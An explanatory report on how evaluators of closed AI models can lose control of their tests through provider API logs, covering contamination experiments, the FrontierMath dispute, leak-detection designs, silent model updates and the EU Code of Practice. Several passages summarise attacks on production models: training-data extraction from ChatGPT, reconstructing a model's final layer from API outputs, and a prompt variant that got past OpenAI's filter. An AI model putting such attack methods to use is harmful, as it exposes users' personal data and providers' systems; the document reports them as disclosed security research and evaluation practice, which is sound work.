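A provider that receives a question doesn't necessarily receive the answer. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, and Epoch scores the result. The correct answer never has to leave Epoch. The provider may have a record of the model's attempt, which is sometimes right, but nothing in the prompt shows when it is.

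A provider could try to work out the answers itself. A specialist would need several hours to solve a typical FrontierMath problem, but the answers to the team's honesty scenarios are obvious. Anyone who reads a scenario about a hidden mistake can see that the model ought to admit it. Withholding the answer key therefore protects a mathematics test much better than it protects most tests of a model's behaviour.

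Exposing a test to a company changes a model's score only if the company trains the model on the material or repeatedly uses the test to choose between versions of the model. Training on the questions alone may help somewhat, but training on questions with correct answers lets the model memorise the answers. A company could also train on the test by accident, if logged prompts went into its training data and nobody checked them for test questions.

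### What a partial leak does to a score

Suppose a model would admit its mistakes in 40% of the team's 300 scenarios, but 75 of the scenarios have leaked into its training data and it now passes all of those. It still passes 40% of the other 225, which is 90, so its total is 165 out of 300, or 55%.

If the true score is p and a fraction c of the questions has leaked, the expected score is c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p). With p = 0.40 and c = 0.25, this gives 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.55.

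The formula assumes that the model always gets leaked questions right, that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest on average, and that the leak doesn't affect the other questions. If training on the leaked scenarios raised the model's success on them to only 60%, the total would be 45%. If the model would have failed all 75 leaked scenarios without the leak, the total would be 65%. If it would have passed them all anyway, the leak would not change the total.

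A test owner can look for a leak by writing fresh questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores, but this takes many questions. With 50 fresh scenarios and a true score of 40%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 7 percentage points in either direction. A 15-point gap between the old and new sets would be barely large enough to take seriously.

### Deliberate contamination

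A model's accuracy on leaked questions depends partly on how many times they appeared in its training data. To measure this, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch and deliberately mixed copies of a test called MATH into the training text. MATH has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The number of copies ranged from none to 3,162, and the team trained one model for each combination of size and number of copies.

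With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores reached the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up roughly 2% of all its training text. An evaluator who runs every question 100 times might leave 100 copies in a provider's log, but they would be a far smaller share of the text used to train a leading model.

Even one copy had a measurable effect, though not on the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when the model predicts their text better. From the uncontaminated models, they estimated that the loss would never fall below 3.594, however much computing power went into training on clean text. Almost all the models trained with even a single copy got below that limit. With 316 copies, the estimated limit fell to 0.0347. These limits come from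 extending a fitted curve to infinite computing power, so they are less certain than the measured scores.

The models had memorised the test and learned no general mathematics from it. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to those of uncontaminated models, which were almost zero for models this small. Scores also fell when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on long solutions, because one wrong word can lead the model away from the memorised text.

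Later training could also hide or weaken the contamination. Training on more fresh text reduced its effect. After fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems, models that had seen fewer than ten copies predicted the test solutions better, but models that had seen more predicted them worse, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised.

An evaluator who suspects a leak can therefore reword the questions and run them again. If the score drops sharply, the model probably depended on the exact wording. A leak is still possible without a sharp drop, because a much larger model might learn something general from the leaked questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show how contamination and real reasoning ability would interact at that scale.

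The experiment also differs from a leak through an API because the researchers planted complete solutions in the training text, whereas a log of an ordinary test contains the questions and whatever the model answered. Their results show what can happen once a full test is in the training data, but they don't measure how likely a logged prompt is to end up there.

### How test owners limit the exposure

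The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests models on grid puzzles and simple games, calls the tasks it sends to commercial models "semi-private". It requires zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with every provider it tests and signs confidentiality agreements where applicable, but it accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It also limits how many models it tests, partly to reduce exposure, and doesn't enable web search, because a model's searches could spread the tasks.

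ZDR suits these tests unusually well. Its exceptions for flagged text are a serious problem for a team testing cyberattacks, but they hardly matter here because a grid puzzle contains nothing that a misuse classifier should flag.

ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the foundation's test, has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private ones, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation uses the fully private tasks to score its competition and gives only a few trusted parties access to them. Running those tasks on a closed model through a commercial API would make them semi-private too.

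About once a year, ARC Prize releases a new version of the test with fresh tasks. Between versions, it compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. It expects public scores to be somewhat inflated because companies can train on the public tasks. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may be leaking as well. This check works poorly once models get nearly everything right, because there is then hardly any room for a gap, whether or not anything has leaked. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third.

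Because of its ZDR rule, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with compulsory 30-day retention, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. It has since published scores for Fable 5.2, and its policy still requires ZDR. It is unclear how ARC Prize and Anthropic resolved the conflict.

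Scale AI, which also sells data labelling, runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on coding, mathematics and other skills. By default, a model can join a leaderboard only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, so the rule doesn't depend on providers deleting anything. Scale AI (2024) gave API logging as the reason in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards*. If it tests an OpenAI model on its coding prompts in May, a new OpenAI model released in August can't join the same leaderboard unless Scale AI replaces the prompts.

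This rule makes it hard to measure whether a company's models are improving. Scale AI planned to refresh the prompts several times a year. It allowed exceptions for major launches where it thought the risk was low, and would show those models in grey with a note about the risk. A later copy of the leaderboard site keeps the first-exposure rule, but Scale AI now combines private datasets with open-source ones, which the rule can't protect.

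Cruz and Aji (2026) write in *LLM Olympiad* that Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, has a public and a private set. Developers can measure their progress on the public questions and later request an evaluation on the private ones, which can expose a model that has memorised the public set. But if a closed model is evaluated through its provider's API, the provider receives the private questions, and they become a weaker check on its next model.

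Epoch AI's arrangement for FrontierMath is different because one of the tested companies, OpenAI, paid for the test and owns most of it.

| Test | What a tested company receives | Main protection | Second hidden set | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Semi-private tasks, without answers | ZDR and confidentiality agreements | Yes, kept away from commercial APIs | A new version about once a year |
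| SEAL | The prompts | A developer's models qualify only at first exposure | None announced | Several refreshes a year planned |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI: most problems and solutions. Others: the problems, when Epoch tests them | Solutions withheld for some problems; a verbal promise from OpenAI not to train | Yes, though OpenAI was to receive the problem statements for the original one | Corrections in 2026; a harder tier added earlier |

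### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems to keep them secret and not to discuss them by email or use shared online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved just over 25% of the problems, while other companies' models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper appeared with an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support.

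In January a contractor on the project complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the funding. The contractor thought most people had expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers fully private and run all the tests itself. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI could see the questions and answers, and knew of no agreement that stopped it from training on them.

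Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the institute had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use them in training, and added that companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. People discussing the dispute at the time quoted OpenAI as saying it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

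Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of Epoch's contract with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch admitted that it hadn't done so consistently.

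The critics made two good points about the promise not to train. First, it was only verbal, and even a written promise would be hard for an outsider to check. Second, OpenAI could gain a lot without training on the problems. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can use it to compare many small experimental models and keep the design that scores best. An outside evaluator who tests only finished models doesn't give the company that kind of feedback.

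Besiroglu had written that a held-out set of problems "unseen" by OpenAI would allow independent checks. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing that set. He believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI would receive the statements of all 50 held-out problems, but not the solutions. *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, an essay on the economist Paul Romer's website, objected that problems whose statements OpenAI owned could not show how o3 did on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen.

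The objection to the word "unseen" is correct, but early access mostly just changes when OpenAI receives the problem statements. It would have received them anyway once Epoch tested one of its models on them. With early access, it would have time to hire mathematicians to solve the problems before the first test instead of before the second.

Epoch published its own test of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored lower than OpenAI had reported, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Differences in the model's version or settings could explain the lower score. The gap isn't evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because a model that had memorised them should do well whoever runs the test.

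Tier 4, a later set of still harder problems, provides better evidence. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems Epoch used for testing, with their solutions, while Epoch held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out group. That is 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, because memorised solutions should have produced a higher rate on the problems OpenAI had. But eight problems are too few to settle much, and the two groups may not be equally hard.

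For one of those runs, Epoch entered the problems into the ChatGPT website because GPT-5 Pro had no API yet. It also tested Google's and xAI's models through their web apps. All three companies therefore received the held-out problem statements through consumer products, whose terms can allow training unless the user opts out. Epoch doesn't mention which settings it used. The models could also search the web. Epoch allowed this because looking up mathematics papers is a legitimate way to solve the problems, whereas ARC Prize avoids it.

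### Looking for a leak through the logs

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a provider training on a private test taken from its API logs. The allegation that OpenAI searched its API logs for the Times's published examples doesn't concern training.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because only the provider would have the evidence. People who followed the FrontierMath dispute had to guess. One commenter, who had originally dismissed the idea that companies would extract test questions from their logs, later called it only somewhat unlikely and tentatively put the odds against it at two to one or more. They thought bad publicity, uneasy staff and internal privacy rules would discourage it, but had become less confident in OpenAI's management.

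Evidence that models have memorised public tests is only weak evidence that developers train on private tests from their API logs. Cruz and Aji describe an experiment in which researchers wrote new school mathematics questions to match GSM8k, a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new questions. Those models had probably trained on GSM8k or something close to it, but anyone can download GSM8k, so their developers didn't need API logs to get it.

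A sudden jump in a private test's scores can also have several explanations. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the test's format became public, so it could have trained on similar puzzles without having the actual tasks. On a separate private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. Either training on similar puzzles or a leak of the ARC tasks could produce that pattern, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine whether the tasks leaked.

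An evaluator could get better evidence by planting a marker. The university team might write a few extra scenarios about an invented company with an odd name, send them to one provider through one API account, and use them nowhere else. If that provider's next model could complete the details, the logs would be the most likely source, provided the team was sure nobody had leaked the scenarios another way. A negative result would prove little, because in experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, a few copies of a test barely affected what the models wrote. The subtler trace showed up only in the probabilities the models assigned to each word, which closed APIs often don't reveal in full.

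### What hidden questions cost

Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, about nineteen months after it first announced the test. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. During those months people compared models by their scores on a test with many faulty problems, and hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could have noticed. OpenAI had most of the solutions, so it was better placed than its competitors to spot a wrong one.

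Public tests contain errors too, but outsiders can find them. Cruz and Aji give the example of GSM8k, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. On a corrected version, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. Schaeffer and colleagues were able to check a widely used program for scoring mathematics tests because the program was open-source and the MATH test was public. They found that it marked about 30% of the official MATH solutions wrong, and they worked with its developers to fix it.

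Withholding the scenarios from readers is a particular problem for safety tests, because people often disagree about what a good answer is. If the university team reports that a model admits its mistakes in only 40% of cases, the company may reply that the scenarios are unrealistic or the grading is too harsh. Readers can't judge who is right without seeing the scenarios. The company may have them in its logs, so it could be the only outsider able to criticise them in detail. Publishing 30 of the 300 scenarios would let readers judge the style and the grading, but not whether the other 270 contain errors.

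Some researchers would keep a test secret only until they have used it. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) generate a new test every six months from recent scientific papers. The tasks include putting shuffled sentences back in order, filling a gap and choosing the passage that comes next. After one round of testing, they publish the questions and never use them as a private test again. Model rankings on these tests correlated fairly well (0.61 to 0.76) with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

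Cruz and Aji propose running the tests more like a school exam. Companies would commit to a fixed version of a model before the organisers ran any questions. The organisers would test every model with the same software, then release the questions, the scoring code and the results. They would publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted exam beforehand to prove that they hadn't changed the questions.

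Under either plan, a provider's logs matter much less. The company still receives the questions, but it can't change the model that evaluators have already tested, and the questions will soon be public anyway. However, evaluators have to test next year's model on different questions, so they can't tell as easily whether it has improved. They also need someone to write those questions. Software can shuffle the sentences of a scientific paper, but people need weeks to write and check 300 believable scenarios about hidden mistakes.

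Epoch AI has also begun using problems that need no secrecy because nobody had solved them when it chose them. No model can have memorised an answer that didn't exist when its training data ended. For one such collection, in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, and promises to offer it on uniform terms and never exclusively to one company. For another, a set of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, it lists every known solution and publishes some of the models' proofs and full working. Each problem is useful only until someone solves it, and the method doesn't work for the team's honesty scenarios, where the right answer was known from the start.

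## Changes to a model before the findings are published

A provider can change its model before readers of the paper repeat its experiment. Suppose the university team finds in December that a model hides its earlier mistake in 60% of scenarios, and publishes the result in March. In April a reader runs the same scenarios and gets 20%. The team may well have measured correctly, but the reader can't tell that from the new result.

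The failure rate could have fallen for four reasons. The team may have told the provider about the problem. Staff at the provider may have read the prompts after a classifier flagged them, and fixed what they saw. The provider may have released a routine update without knowing about the test. Or the model may be unchanged, but a new filter blocks some requests or a router sends them to a different model. The team knows whether it told the provider, but it has to infer the rest from outside.

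### Two disclosures, by date

People who find a security flaw usually report it privately to the company and allow a fixed time for repairs, often 90 days, before they publish. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) followed this custom with *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which reported a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data word for word. They recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200.

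The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* gives the dates. On 11 July 2023 one of the researchers noticed odd behaviour while working on another paper. On 31 July they matched long stretches of the output to a public dataset and understood what they had found. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

It is less clear when OpenAI acted. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account of security research at the software company Dropbox, says in one place that OpenAI began filtering such prompts after the paper came out, and in another that it had already begun by then. In their experiments, OpenAI's API still accepted prompts of this kind on 26 October, eight weeks after the company received the draft, but refused one on 4 January 2024. When the news site 404 Media covered the paper, it tried to repeat the finding in ChatGPT and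 got a refusal. A reader who tested the finding that way would have seen no sign of it, even though it was correct.

In January, Dropbox's engineers found that a slight variant of the prompt got past OpenAI's filter and worked on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported this on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking the variant too. Nasr's team had warned in its blog post that a company can easily block one exploit, but that it is much harder to fix the underlying weakness, in this case the model's memorisation of its training data. In a later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) confirm that the original attack no longer works but that the general problem remains. They claim success only against the versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI was running during their experiments.

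*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary API responses carried enough information to reconstruct a model's final layer, or at least to measure its width. OpenAI gave permission before the team extracted anything from its models, and afterwards confirmed the results. It also asked the team not to publish the width of its GPT-3.5 Turbo models. The team agreed and deleted its data.

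According to their blog post on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had a working demonstration in November 2023 and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month. Both companies restricted using two API settings together, which made the attack more expensive but still possible.

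| | Training-data extraction | Recovering part of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers understood the flaw | 31 July 2023 | October 2023 |
| They told the provider | 30 August 2023 | December 2023 |
| The provider made its first change | Between 26 October 2023 and 4 January 2024 | OpenAI on 3 March 2024, Google shortly before |
| The paper appeared | 28 November 2023 | March 2024 |

OpenAI's change also broke some of the researchers' software. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, preserves their note that one tool worked on OpenAI's API before 3 March 2024, "but not anymore". Readers can still check the method on open models, whose true width is public, but they can't repeat the original measurement in the same way.

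Both changes followed a report from the researchers, which is enough to explain them even if nobody at OpenAI read the logs. OpenAI could also have learned of the training-data flaw in other ways. Nasr's team was sending it prompts in July and August 2023, and other people had publicly posted the same trick by early August, though they didn't realise that the output was training data. Since the API still accepted such prompts in late October, it seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI had spotted the problem in the logs and rushed to fix it.

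### Why a provider should repair early

The text that ChatGPT leaked included a real email address and phone number. The case for repairing a flaw like that before publication is very strong, because anybody can copy the method once the paper is out. Waiting also doesn't keep a flaw secret. Carlini and colleagues argue that malicious people would probably have found the flaw they reported anyway, and another group did find it independently. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo that same month in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, although OpenAI had asked Carlini's team to withhold the figure.

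This argument doesn't depend on how the provider learned of the flaw. If OpenAI's staff had seen in an evaluator's logs that a model was leaking phone numbers, they would have been wrong to leave users exposed until the evaluator's paper was ready. The argument is weaker for the university team's honesty scenarios, which give an attacker nothing to copy, but users would still be better off with a model that admits its mistakes.

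Evaluators have a fair complaint when the provider makes a narrow repair and says nothing. Readers then try the published examples, see them fail, and conclude that the problem has gone. The provider can avoid this by announcing what it changed and when. Early repair also doesn't require a long silence. OpenAI asked Dropbox for a 90-day disclosure period, blocked the variant within five days, and let the company publish after 55. (A European code of practice also limits how long some publications can be delayed.)

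### Changes that have nothing to do with the test

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In its best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. An evaluator who had been testing refusals that spring might have suspected that OpenAI had changed the model in response to the tests.

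Most of the drop in GPT-4's prime-number score reflects a change in whether the model wrote out its working, rather than a loss of mathematical ability. The March version worked through the problem in steps, as the prompt asked, and its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged four. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, even the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version answered "composite" about 99% of the time, so its score of about 50% reflected the share of composites in the test, which was half of the 1,000 numbers. Outsiders can check these results because Chen and colleagues released their prompts and all the responses.

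Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*: OpenAI had openly labelled the March and June models as separate versions, so the comparison can't show whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

To look for that, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints at ten providers. They recorded the log probabilities, which express how likely each possible next token is. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared each average with the one from the next 24:

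S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a₁ is the average log probability of the first token before the possible change, b₁ is its average afterwards, and n is the number of tokens. The researchers flagged a suspected change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. In laboratory tests, the underlying method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

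Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes. All but three were in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and host. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, one on xAI's 14 and two on Microsoft Azure's four, including one in Azure's copy of GPT-4o. The sample didn't include Anthropic or Google.

The result for OpenAI is mildly reassuring for an evaluator who uses a fixed version of one of its models. But this method would miss a filter that acts only on suspicious requests, because such a filter wouldn't react to the letter "x". The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked providers about some of the changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

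Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the outputs that reveal a model's width can also help outsiders audit its updates. A provider that restricts these outputs to protect its model also makes silent changes harder to detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which the auditor gets only the model's answers.

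### Requests that a different model answers

A provider can change a test result without changing the model. In 2024, ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of writing certain people's names, but OpenAI's API wrote them normally (Willison, 2024). A reader who used the API to check an evaluator's finding from the ChatGPT website would not have seen the error.

A more serious version of this problem arose with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology visibly passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. For requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them, Anthropic instead used a hidden safeguard that would give the user a worse answer without notice. In the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that it limited Claude's effectiveness on these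 requests (quoted in Willison 2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the immediate outcry among AI researchers.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's reversal on 10 June, the day after the release. The next day, Anthropic's developer account announced that "flagged requests will visibly fall back to Opus 4.8" (WinBuzzer, 2026).

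The hidden version would have been especially bad for safety research. Evaluators want to know whether a model can speed up AI development, and the obvious test is to give it the kind of work that Anthropic was restricting. If Fable 5 had scored low, they couldn't have told whether it was weak at the work or the safeguard was holding it back.

Visible fallback solves that problem only if the evaluator records which model produced each answer. Suppose the university team sends 300 cyberattack scenarios to Fable, and 60 of them fall back to Opus. If Fable helps in half of the 240 scenarios it answers and Opus helps in 10% of the rest, the models help in 120 + 6 = 126 scenarios, or 42%. If Anthropic then makes its classifier more sensitive, so that 120 scenarios fall back, the same rates give 90 + 12 = 102 scenarios, or 34%. The score is 8 percentage points lower, although neither model has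 changed.

The 42% is a reasonable measure of the service that customers get, but not of Fable itself. Using only the 240 scenarios that Fable answered doesn't quite fix this, because the classifier removed the scenarios that looked most dangerous.

### Testing for a fix drawn from the logs

None of these histories or studies documents a provider using an evaluator's logs to fix a failure before publication. As with training on private test sets, the lack of a documented case proves little, and Anthropic's terms, at least, do not rule out such a fix.

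An evaluator could look for such a fix by submitting only half of a test at first. For example, it writes 200 prompts in matched pairs and flips a coin to decide which prompt in each pair to send to the provider early. It keeps the other 100 off the provider's systems, so it also doesn't use the provider's models to edit or grade them. Some months later, it runs all 200 prompts on the same day, under the same model name and settings.

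| | Exposed half | Withheld half |
|---|---|---|
| Early failure rate | 60% | Not tested; expected to be 60% |
| Later failure rate | 20% | 50% |
| Fall | 40 points | 10 points |

The exposed half has improved by 40 − 10 = 30 points more than the withheld half. The expected 60% cancels out of this calculation, so the result equals the later gap between the halves, 50 − 20 = 30. The comparison depends on the halves having been equally hard to begin with, which the coin flips make likely. With 100 prompts in each half, chance would typically move the gap by about 6 points, so 30 points would be hard to dismiss as luck.

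A routine update could explain the 10 points that both halves share. The extra 30 points need an explanation tied to the exposed prompts, such as training on their text or a filter that matches their wording. If the team had kept the prompts away from everyone else and switched data sharing off, the logs would be the most likely source. Even then, the result wouldn't show that a person had read the prompts, because an automated system could have added flagged prompts to a classifier's training data.

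A major limitation of the test is that it can detect a shallow patch but not a good repair. Suppose the provider's engineers read the 100 exposed prompts, work out why the model hides its mistakes, and fix the cause. Both halves might then fall to 20%. The extra fall would be zero, as it would be after a routine update that happened to help. OpenAI's first filter against the training-data attack was a shallow patch, since it blocked the published form of the prompt but missed Dropbox's variant.

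The team could reduce the blind spot by randomising whole weaknesses instead of single prompts. It might find ten unrelated weaknesses in a model it can run privately, choose five at random, and test only those through the provider's API. If all five later improved more than any of the other five, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because those five are only one of the 252 possible choices. This takes far more work, and the team would have to keep quiet about weaknesses that may be hurting users, which would be hard to justify for anything dangerous.

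Either design works only once, because running the withheld prompts puts them in the provider's logs too.

### Keeping evidence of the original result

A later test may produce a different result, so evaluators need evidence of what happened in the first one, though each kind of evidence can prove only something fairly limited.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
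| Dated model version | Which version the provider said it was running | Whether the model, filters and hidden instructions really stayed the same |
| Saved prompts and outputs | How the evaluator got from the answers to the score | Whether the saved answers are genuine |
| Published hash of those files | The files existed in exactly that form by a certain date | Whether the model produced the answers in them |
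| Hash of the model itself | The host is offering the same model file as before | Whether the filters around it have changed |
| The provider's confirmation | The provider accepted the result | Anything the provider declines to discuss |

A dated version is more useful than a general name, which can point to a different model next month. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine providers and found that `deepseek-chat` had covered ten releases in nineteen months. All nine providers offered versioned names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to.

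The version named in the API's reply is still only the provider's claim. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let an outsider verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report. The software around the model can also change even when the dated name doesn't. One of the models in Carlini's study was `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106`, a fixed version, and OpenAI's change to the API still interfered with the experiment. Providers eventually retire old versions, although another host may keep one longer. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September.

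Saved replies let critics regrade them and dispute the scoring. The team should save the exact prompt, the settings, the time, the full reply and the model name returned with it. These records would not satisfy a reader who suspected the team of making up the replies.

A hash helps with a narrower suspicion, that the team altered its results before publishing them. It is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code. If the team publishes the hash of its results file in December and the file itself in March, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is unchanged. Until March, the hash reveals nothing useful about the prompts, provided the file contains enough random text that nobody can guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. In the exposed-and-withheld test, the team should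 publish a hash of both lists before it sends the first prompt. Otherwise a critic could say that the team sorted the prompts into the two lists after seeing the results.

Replicate, which runs other developers' models, publishes a hash identifying each version and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can return to the same one. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host they examined, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

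The team could also ask a second group to run a sample of the prompts from its own account on the same day. This gives readers independent evidence, but it means letting another group see those prompts. Confirmation from the provider is more persuasive, because the provider has the most to gain from denying a bad result. Carlini's team got confirmation from OpenAI, but had to tell the company about the attack first.

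## The European code's rule on evaluators' data

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives some evaluators a say in what the provider does with their tests. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The code, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, describes in detail how a company can do this. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it some other way.

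### Who has signed, and what changed in August 2026

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It adds that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. The Commission doesn't list signatories by chapter, but xAI is the only exception it notes, so the other large providers on the list have very probably signed the safety chapter too. Some smaller ones may not have, since the Commission makes that chapter optional for companies without a model that poses systemic risk. Meta has not signed the code at all, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

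The Act's duties for these companies began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of its questions concerned independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the companies it wrote to.

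A signatory that breaks the code doesn't automatically break the law, and it can withdraw its signature at any time. The main pressure on signatories comes indirectly from the Commission, which focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code and warns that companies outside it may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Two promises about the same kind of data

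The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets a stricter rule for evaluators who take part in a company's formal risk assessment than for those who get access after release.

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter contains the stricter rule. Before releasing a model, signatories must fully assess its systemic risks, which includes having qualified independent evaluators test it. Signatories promise not to undermine the integrity of these tests by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs without express permission". They must repeat the assessment in some circumstances, for example if the model's abilities change materially, so the promise also covers evaluators they bring in for a reassessment after release.

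Measure 3.5, despite the similar number, is a separate provision about monitoring models that are already on the market. It opens with a general duty to gather information about how a model behaves in use, and gives eleven examples of how to do so, such as collecting user feedback or supporting independent research. To help with this monitoring, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

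- the most capable version on the market, judged by the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that hasn't learned to refuse requests.

Evaluators have to apply for access, and each signatory publishes its selection criteria. The signatory may provide access through an API. It promises to access, store or analyse evaluators' results only "to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model", and not to train its models on evaluators' inputs or outputs without express permission.

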